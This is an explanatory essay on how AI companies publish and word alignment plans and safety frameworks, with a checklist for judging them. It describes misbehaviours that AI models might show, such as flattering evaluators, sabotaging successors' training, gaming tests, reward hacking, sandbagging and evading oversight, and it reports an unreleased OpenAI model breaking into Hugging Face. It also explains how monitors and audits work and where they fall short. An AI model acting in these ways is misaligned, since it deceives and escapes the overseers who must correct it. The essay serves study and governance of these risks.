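# Corporate alignment plans: what AI companies promise, how to judge a published plan, and how it can be enforced

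## What an alignment plan is and why companies publish one

An alignment plan is a published account of how an AI company intends to keep its present and future models aligned. A model is aligned when it pursues the aims, and keeps to the limits, that its developers and users intend. A model that fails to do this is misaligned. Companies rarely call the account an "alignment plan", and it may appear in an essay, a research post or a policy with numbered versions. Most of these documents come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

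Suppose a company trains a model to find faults in software. People score the model's reviews, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. This works on a short program, because people can check the review themselves. They can't do that for a program of a million lines, so a confident all-clear may score better than an admission that half the code went unread. A model that learns to give the all-clear is misaligned, however good it is at finding faults, because training has rewarded it for pleasing the people who score it instead of reporting the faults the company wanted found. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) warned that the company's models might learn to tell human evaluators what they want to hear.

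The difficulty grows with the model's ability, which is the main reason to plan before more capable systems exist. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Anthropic added that some failures may appear only once systems are clever enough to deceive people, and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A company that waits for clear evidence of these problems before planning may therefore get it too late to use.

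Some safeguards are also slow to build. *What AI companies should do*, from the website AI Lab Watch, gives the example of protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Stopping the strongest state attackers probably requires physical changes to data centres. A company that starts this work only when it has a dangerous model must either run the model unprotected or pause while less scrupulous rivals move ahead.

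Alignment plans are limited because nobody can plan in detail for a system that hasn't been built. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 with the maxim "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and described its research plans as short-term bets. AI Lab Watch suggests addressing the problem by writing plans in the form "if this warning sign appears, we will do that". People can then agree on a response without agreeing on which dangers will come. Even someone who thinks the danger is remote can sign, because they don't expect the warning sign to appear.

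### The first plans, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI's post of August 2022 described a research strategy. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed to train models on human ratings, then train models to help people do the rating, and finally have models do alignment research. They had some evidence for the second step, since people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when the model also wrote criticisms of them. They also listed ways the approach could fail, including that the least capable model able to help with the research might already be too dangerous to use. The post gave no dates and did not specify any finding that would make the company stop.

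Outsiders soon criticized OpenAI's plan. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, an online post from late 2022, is followed by a list of essays that respond to the plan or to other organisations' safety work. One essay, from January 2023, has a title calling the plan "not S.M.A.R.T.", a management acronym for goals that are specific, measurable and dated. In a reply, someone apparently from OpenAI asked for more critiques.

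Anthropic's broader essay of March 2023 set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment will prove, and the research each would call for. In it, the company also said it would soon commit not to develop models past a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It published these commitments in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first safety framework, a company policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. The level of capability that triggers a requirement is called a capability threshold. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. OpenAI adopted its own Preparedness Framework later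 in 2023.

Governments then asked for more commitments of this kind. Seven companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Morar and Trivedi (2023) welcomed these in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* but found them vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

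In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This kind of promise, to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards are not ready, is called a pause commitment.

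The wording leaves most of the judgement to the companies. They choose the risk thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and assess whether the remaining risk falls below those thresholds. They may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

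Many signatories published frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks. Others did less. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

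### The documents and the questions to bring to them

Seven kinds of document now carry parts of a company's plan.

| Kind of document | The reader's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essay or statement of principles | What does the company believe about the risks, and why does it build AI all the same? | Anthropic's essay of 2023 |
| Research strategy | By what methods does it hope to align future models? | OpenAI's post of 2022 |
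| Safety framework | Which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards? | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Behaviour specification | How should the model itself behave? | Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models |
| Dated roadmap | What will the company finish, and by when? | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Risk report | How dangerous are the company's models now, and why did it go ahead? | Anthropic's Risk Reports, a requirement since 2026 |
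| Safety case | Why should anyone accept that this system is safe enough for this use? | The argument for each deployment that AI Lab Watch wants outside auditors to see |

A behaviour specification describes the model, while the other documents describe the company or its evidence. A company could keep every promise in its safety framework and still ship a model that doesn't follow its specification. Risk reports and safety cases are easy to confuse. A risk report periodically assesses the risk from a company's models and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is acceptably safe in a given use, and critics can challenge each step. A single document may serve several of these purposes, so its title is a poor guide to its contents.

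### Commitments, goals, recommendations and forecasts

The kind of sentence matters more than the kind of document. For example, a company could write any of the following invented sentences about one safeguard, a monitor that checks every action its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) take on the company's computers.

- "We will not run an agent on our own systems unless a monitor checks every action it takes."
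- "We aim to have a monitor on every internal agent by 30 June 2027."
- "All frontier developers should monitor every agent they run internally."
- "We expect that monitors will cover all our internal agents by the middle of 2027."

A company that writes "we will" makes a commitment, so if it says it will monitor all its AI agents, a single unmonitored agent is a breach. "We aim" states a goal, often with a date, that the company says it may miss or change. If it aims to have monitors in place by July 2027 and doesn't, it has missed its goal but hasn't broken its word. "All frontier developers should" introduces a recommendation for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow alone. "We expect" introduces a forecast, so if the monitors never arrive, the company has only predicted wrongly.

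Commitments can also be conditional. If a safeguard would be costly and of little use when only one company adopts it, AI Lab Watch recommends that the company promise to adopt it once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will too. A competitor clause instead lets a company relax or withhold a safeguard when rivals do not apply it.

Real documents mix these kinds of sentences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) clearly separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. A footnote describes the column for the company's own plans as a summary of commitments, but the column includes a forecast, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column". The same column uses "we will" for a set of ambitious security research projects. Those projects also appear in Anthropic's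 roadmap, and the policy's introduction describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". To know what would count as a breach, a reader has to trace each line back to the document it came from.

Readers disagree about essays for the same reason. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "we should" act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there is enough evidence against it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such statements as commitments the company must answer for. By the definitions above, Anthropic's statement is a principle, and no particular act would break it. The criticism is still reasonable, since employees and investors may have relied on the statement.

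### Reasons to publish, and reasons to hold back

Specialists were early supporters of publishing alignment plans. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term meant companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people and 51 replied. One optional statement was that labs should publish their strategies for ensuring that their systems are safe and aligned. Of the 39 who answered it, 19 agreed strongly, 16 agreed somewhat, one was neutral, three did not know, and nobody disagreed. Respondents who worked at the labs were, if anything, slightly more supportive than the others. This is good evidence that few experts opposed the idea, but poor evidence about what a plan should contain,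 because the statement was abstract and the researchers did not ask for reasons.

Companies publish alignment plans partly because a public promise gives their own staff a deadline and an argument to use on colleagues. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the successes of its policy. A written rule also makes lapses visible. In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval set by its policy ran out, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

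A published plan gives outsiders something to check and compare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points out that if a company states in advance who will test a model and how long they will have, anyone can ask afterwards whether it did as it said. When one company gives clear and accurate information, it is also easier to notice that another is vague. Rivals benefit too, which OpenAI welcomed in 2022 when it wrote that it wanted every developer to use the best alignment techniques.

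Lawmakers can build on what companies have already tried. Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write them into law. This has partly happened. GovAI reports that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's.

Companies also have serious reasons to withhold information. Some of it is commercially valuable. Belfield notes that training dates and the amount of computing power would reveal release plans and costs to competitors. Other details would help attackers. AI Lab Watch, which generally wants more openness, accepts that some safety practices work better when their details, or even their existence, stay secret. Companies tend to compromise by disclosing a measure but withholding its details. For example, Anthropic's 2024 list of planned security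 measures included decoys, such as fake model weights, to catch intruders, but did not describe where they would be placed.

Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should share the fuller version with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield applies this to security, suggesting that a company could state publicly that its protection is sufficient and tell the government which measures it has in place. That division is sensible, though it gives the public no way to test the company's claim. The need for secrecy can justify withholding details, but it gives a company little excuse for having no public plan at all.

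The objection that publishing a plan reduces a company's flexibility is harder to answer. Anthropic's first policy required tests to leave a margin for a sixfold scale-up of the model. The company later admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin, and it rewrote the rule. Participants at a workshop alongside the 2023 survey also raised a legal worry, that a risk a company has identified and disclosed could become evidence against it in court.

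A cautious company can reduce both dangers by publishing goals and forecasts instead of commitments. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't follow in practice, and a goal that is labeled as a goal is at least honest. But publishing goals loses some of the benefit of publishing commitments, and publishing forecasts loses more. If a company publishes only forecasts, its staff have no deadline to meet and its critics can't point to a broken commitment.

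## What the companies have promised

The large AI companies use much the same alignment methods. They differ more in what they have committed to do, which is clear only from a close reading of the wording. Anthropic is the easiest to start with because it publishes its own plans alongside its advice to the industry.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. That was the fifth version in less than five months, so anyone who quotes the policy should give the version number. The policy has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. The other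 two, for misalignment and for automated research, are directly relevant to alignment.

The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act on their own and conceal what they do. Anthropic worries that such a system could commit irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety.

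At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The developer could cite restrictions on what the model can reach, tests showing that it lacks the skill to sabotage unnoticed, monitoring of its behaviour, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic itself promises only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but does not guarantee this because models may become able to detect and manipulate tests. Sabotage by a Claude model would therefore not break Anthropic's promise, though publishing a Risk Report that left out its monitoring would.

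A model can reach the automated research threshold in two ways. It might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Alternatively, automation might plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

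Anthropic clarified the wording of this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, so that a model doesn't meet the test of pace if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore be doing much of the research while overall progress looked ordinary, and only the test of replacing staff would detect this.

Most of the alignment methods that Anthropic names appear in its plans for this threshold. It trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a written specification of how they should behave, by favouring responses that fit the text. Anthropic also intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI models search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the constitution. This is a form of AI-assisted oversight, in which models help people check more work, or harder work,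 than they could alone. However, the models doing the checking may share the faults they are looking for.

Anthropic also plans systematic alignment audits. An auditor puts a model through many situations, including ones that tempt it to misbehave, and looks for tendencies that ordinary use wouldn't reveal. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during it. Anthropic therefore wants its audits to include interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, so that the auditor has evidence besides the model's answers. It also plans to have people try to defeat the audits. One way is to train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the auditors find it. Anthropic writes "we will" before these measures, but it leaves the details largely to its non-binding roadmap.

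The policy contains two promises to delay development. Both apply only to models past the automated research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety and delay until it does.

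If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises are narrow. They depend on a threshold that Anthropic describes as hard to define, and on evidence about competitors that it admits it will often lack. Neither promise applies in a close race against some careless rivals, a situation Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an outsider could hardly prove that the company hadn't done so.

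The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

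It matters who makes these decisions, because they are becoming harder. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier.

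Anthropic uses its firmest language for promises about its own governance, which don't depend on what rivals do. It commits to protecting staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and to keeping its contracts from discouraging former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It also commits to paying an outside party to check, about once a year, whether it followed its procedures.

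### OpenAI

OpenAI has spread its plan over several documents. The most general is a statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. In it, the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from it. This conclusion suits the commercial interests of a company that sells access to its models, and it holds only as long as the mistakes are small enough to learn from.

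OpenAI's methods resemble Anthropic's. It trains its models to a specification called the Model Spec and teaches them to reason about written rules. It cites its earlier work on AI-written criticism, and is exploring ways for models to notice when they are unsure and ask a person. It also wants people to be able to step in and switch systems off, even when those systems run on hardware outside the company's control. OpenAI believes that more intelligent models will help align their successors, but concedes that this is "not yet proven". Almost all of this is worded with phrases such as "we aim to" and "we are exploring", so OpenAI makes very few commitments that it could breach.

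The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that competition will push people to take humans out of the loop once those humans no longer contribute, and asks what the plan is. OpenAI leaves such trade-offs to its safety framework.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

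OpenAI also lists "research categories", which are dangers it understands less well or can't yet test properly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these include models that spread copies of themselves, deliberately do badly in tests, or get round safety mechanisms. A misaligned model might do any of these things. OpenAI's firmest rules therefore concern what a model can do, and its rules on what a model is inclined to do are less developed.

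OpenAI has something close to a pause commitment for models at the Critical level. It says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Read literally, the rule lets OpenAI resume development once it has written the standards down, even if it hasn't met them.

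OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. This clause drew the most attention in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. Accounts differ on who now does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

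In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model evades human oversight.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic of the 2025 framework approved of the direction of its safeguards against misuse but found it unclear how much assurance would be enough. The critic also called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high", but OpenAI had a model at that threshold within seventeen months of publishing the framework.

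On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

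OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Some Astra training and testing met new security standards, while many other Astra jobs remained paused until they could meet them. This arguably falls short of halting development, because some of the work could go on. OpenAI could answer that its rule only requires it to specify the standards first, and that it had started to do so. The framework's current wording supports that answer, which is a good reason to improve it.

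The company also expanded its monitoring of written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and another system can check it for signs of trouble. In OpenAI's new system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of events. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

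OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, on models at least as capable as one called Sol, so nobody has to guess which of those models is dangerous enough to watch. But OpenAI wrote the requirement in the present tense and did not promise to keep it.

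### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, indicates what rules it may adopt. OpenAI argues there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of the aviation or nuclear industries.

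卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, goes through the guidelines in detail. A safety case would have to cover three technical layers:

- **Alignment training.** AI agents look for and repair faulty training tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Staff review the training data, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
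- **Containment.** OpenAI strengthens both the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, and the research systems that host it. Testers attack them continually to find weaknesses, and the company keeps records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The system should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

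Another employee then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team behind the run has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal overseers, such as the board's safety committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The company also prepares a plan for pausing every affected run if something new, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case.

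After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. Employees could ask to see the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation.

This process would be demanding, because one sceptical reviewer could stop a run that everyone else wanted, although the reviewers all work for OpenAI and the company can replace them. However, the guidelines are less binding than they sound. According to the headline on 卜's article, executives hold a veto, but OpenAI presented the list as "initial guidelines that we think should be part of" safety cases. The company was applying them internally and expected to revise them within weeks. They are best read as recommendations that OpenAI had begun to follow, so it could later remove the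 veto without breaking a promise.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also describes the company's safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When staff start to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and on release it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has gone online. For research jobs, OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

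Precise figures like this are welcome because an assessor with access could test them. But the 35 seconds start only after someone has noticed a problem and given the instruction. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something of concern.

When OpenAI writes about stopping development, it mostly addresses the industry and governments. In a statement on AI policy, it promises to advocate a shared international approach to "when and how development should slow or stop", a commitment it could keep without ever slowing its own development. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that at the end of November OpenAI also proposed common safety checks for all leading developers.

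### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind set out its alignment plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. The paper focuses on misuse by people and on misalignment. It does not address honest mistakes by AI systems or harms that no single person or system causes.

The plan depends on several assumptions. Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep building AI much as they do now, by training large models with a great deal of data and computing power. They see no reason for progress to stop at human ability, think very powerful systems are plausible by 2030, and allow that AI could speed up its own development. They also assume that ability grows roughly in step with computing power and research effort, without sudden jumps. The plan relies heavily on this last assumption, which would let researchers learn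 something about the next models by testing safeguards on today's. If ability jumped suddenly, a safeguard might fail the first time it was needed.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train an aligned model. The company plans to do this with its version of AI-assisted oversight, which it calls amplified oversight. In one form, called debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer and point out each other's errors, so that a person can judge a question too hard to judge alone. The second line of defence, in case training fails, is to treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company, by restricting what the model can reach, monitoring what it does and passing suspicious actions to people for review. Interpretability supports both lines. The arrangement is sensible, though both lines could fail together if the monitor is a similar model with the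 same flaw.

The paper is a research agenda that leaves many of its problems open. Google DeepMind sets rules for its own models in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025. The company defines "critical capability levels" for abilities such as cyberattack, help with weapons, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For advanced levels of automated AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

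The framework also covers models that might deceive their developers. Google DeepMind proposes, as a first response, an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The company acknowledges that this will no longer be enough once a model can reason well in ways that nobody can monitor, and that what to do then still needs research.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This is in effect a competitor clause covering much of the document.

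### Meta, xAI and the companies without a framework

Meta's first framework, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no section on misalignment. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk, and not to release one at the "high" level, until it had reduced the danger. It counted a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so it could discount a danger that people could already cause by other means. In April 2026 Meta announced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control over AI systems to the risks it assesses.

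xAI did include loss of control in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, and attached a number to it. Before release, a model has to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe when under pressure to lie. This is a real commitment, because anyone who can run the test can check it. It is also a very low standard. A model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, and the test covers only one of the ways in which a model can be misaligned. xAI further reserved the right to release a model that a test had marked as risky if it judged the benefits to be greater, for instance because the model would help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers.

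Other developers have promised less. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published safety framework from Mistral of France or from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai of China. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one when they signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no such promise. Counting broken promises can make the least forthcoming companies look better than they should, because companies that never sign anything have no promises to break.

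| Company | Document and date | Firmest promise bearing on alignment | Who decides | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | To report its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and the overall risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the Trust | Promises to delay depend on what competitors do |
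| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | To halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI | Safety-case guidelines, September 2026 | None yet, only guidelines | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | OpenAI expects to revise them |
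| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | To review a safety case before releasing a model at a critical level | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on other companies (2025 wording) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 (since succeeded) | None on misalignment | Senior managers | Critical only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Dishonest answers less than half the time on one test | xAI staff | May release if it judges that benefits outweigh risks |
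| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No framework found in July 2026 | None | – | – |

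## How to tell a plan from publicity

A plan differs from publicity in that an outsider could later show that the company had failed to follow it. For example, anyone who runs the MASK test can check whether xAI has kept its promise about honesty. Companies often make grander promises that nobody could show had been broken.

The eleven items in the checklist below are for writing such a plan or judging one. All the quotations are invented and come from the plan of an imaginary company whose AI agents write much of the code that trains its next models.

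| Item | Weak wording | Checkable wording | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure it guards against | "We take the risks of advanced AI seriously." | "Our agents might plant flaws in the code that trains their successors, and our reviewers might miss them." | Whether real incidents are of this kind, or of a kind the company overlooked |
| State to be reached | "Our models will be trustworthy." | "Our reviewers will catch at least 95% of planted flaws." | The catch rate, if the company publishes it |
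| Method | "We use cutting-edge techniques." | "We will start with a second model that reads every change to the code, and replace it if something else works better." | Research papers and released tools |
| Resources | "We are investing heavily in safety." | "This work will get at least 5% of the chip-hours we use in each quarter of 2027, and we will publish the figure." | The quarterly figure, and whether staff dispute it |
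| Dated milestones | "We will make progress over the coming years." | "The catch rate will reach 80% by 30 June 2027 and 95% by 31 December." | Whether a result appears on each date |
| Test of success | "We evaluate our safeguards rigorously." | "An outside team will plant 200 flaws of its own choosing and publish how many we caught." | The outside team's report |
| Trigger for stopping | "We will pause if necessary." | "If the rate falls below 80% after June 2027, agents will lose permission to change training code that day." | A public notice, or logs that an auditor may read |
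| Named decision-maker | "Our leadership will weigh the evidence." | "The head of security decides. Only the board can overrule her, in writing." | Who holds the post, and whether she objects or resigns |
| Exceptions | "Except where circumstances require." | "Agents may keep the permission for up to 72 hours to repair a security fault, and for no other reason." | A notice each time the company uses the exception |
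| Rule for revision | "This is a living document." | "We will publish any change, with reasons, 30 days before it takes effect." | Dated versions and archived copies |
| What happens if the method fails | "We will keep improving." | "If we miss the December target, people will write all training code until an outside reviewer accepts a new method." | Whether the company admits the miss, and what it does next |

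Anyone drafting a plan can try to finish the sentence "We will have broken this plan if..." for each item. If they can't, the item's wording is still weak.

Several items only work together. A target of 95% means little if the company picks flaws that are easy to find, so the imaginary company lets outsiders choose them. A trigger for stopping needs a narrow list of exceptions and someone with the authority to act on it. Otherwise, staff will argue about who can decide and what is exempt on the day the trigger is reached. The resources item needs the most care, because a percentage is meaningless until the company says what it is a percentage of, what period it covers, and who calculates it.

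An outsider can check some commitments in a plan with a web browser, such as whether old versions of a policy are still online. But nobody outside the company can see chip-hours or an agent's permissions, so a checkable commitment about those must also require the company to publish a figure or let someone inspect them.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to align superintelligence, the company's word for AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, who had helped write the 2022 research strategy.

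OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) does well on the first few items. It identifies a clear failure: existing alignment methods relied on people supervising AI, and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align that first system, the team would use AI models to help judge other models' work, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its techniques caught them. OpenAI warned that these priorities would probably change a good deal.

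OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, but set no milestones before then. To succeed, according to a footnote, the team would have to produce "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". It isn't clear who belongs to that community or how anyone would know it was convinced, but the test does let people outside the company judge whether the team succeeded.

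The same footnote covers what happens if OpenAI lacks very high confidence in its solutions: "we hope our findings let us and the community plan appropriately". This is not the decision that the checklist requires. OpenAI did not say that it would slow its work on more capable models if alignment research fell behind, or name anyone who would make that choice.

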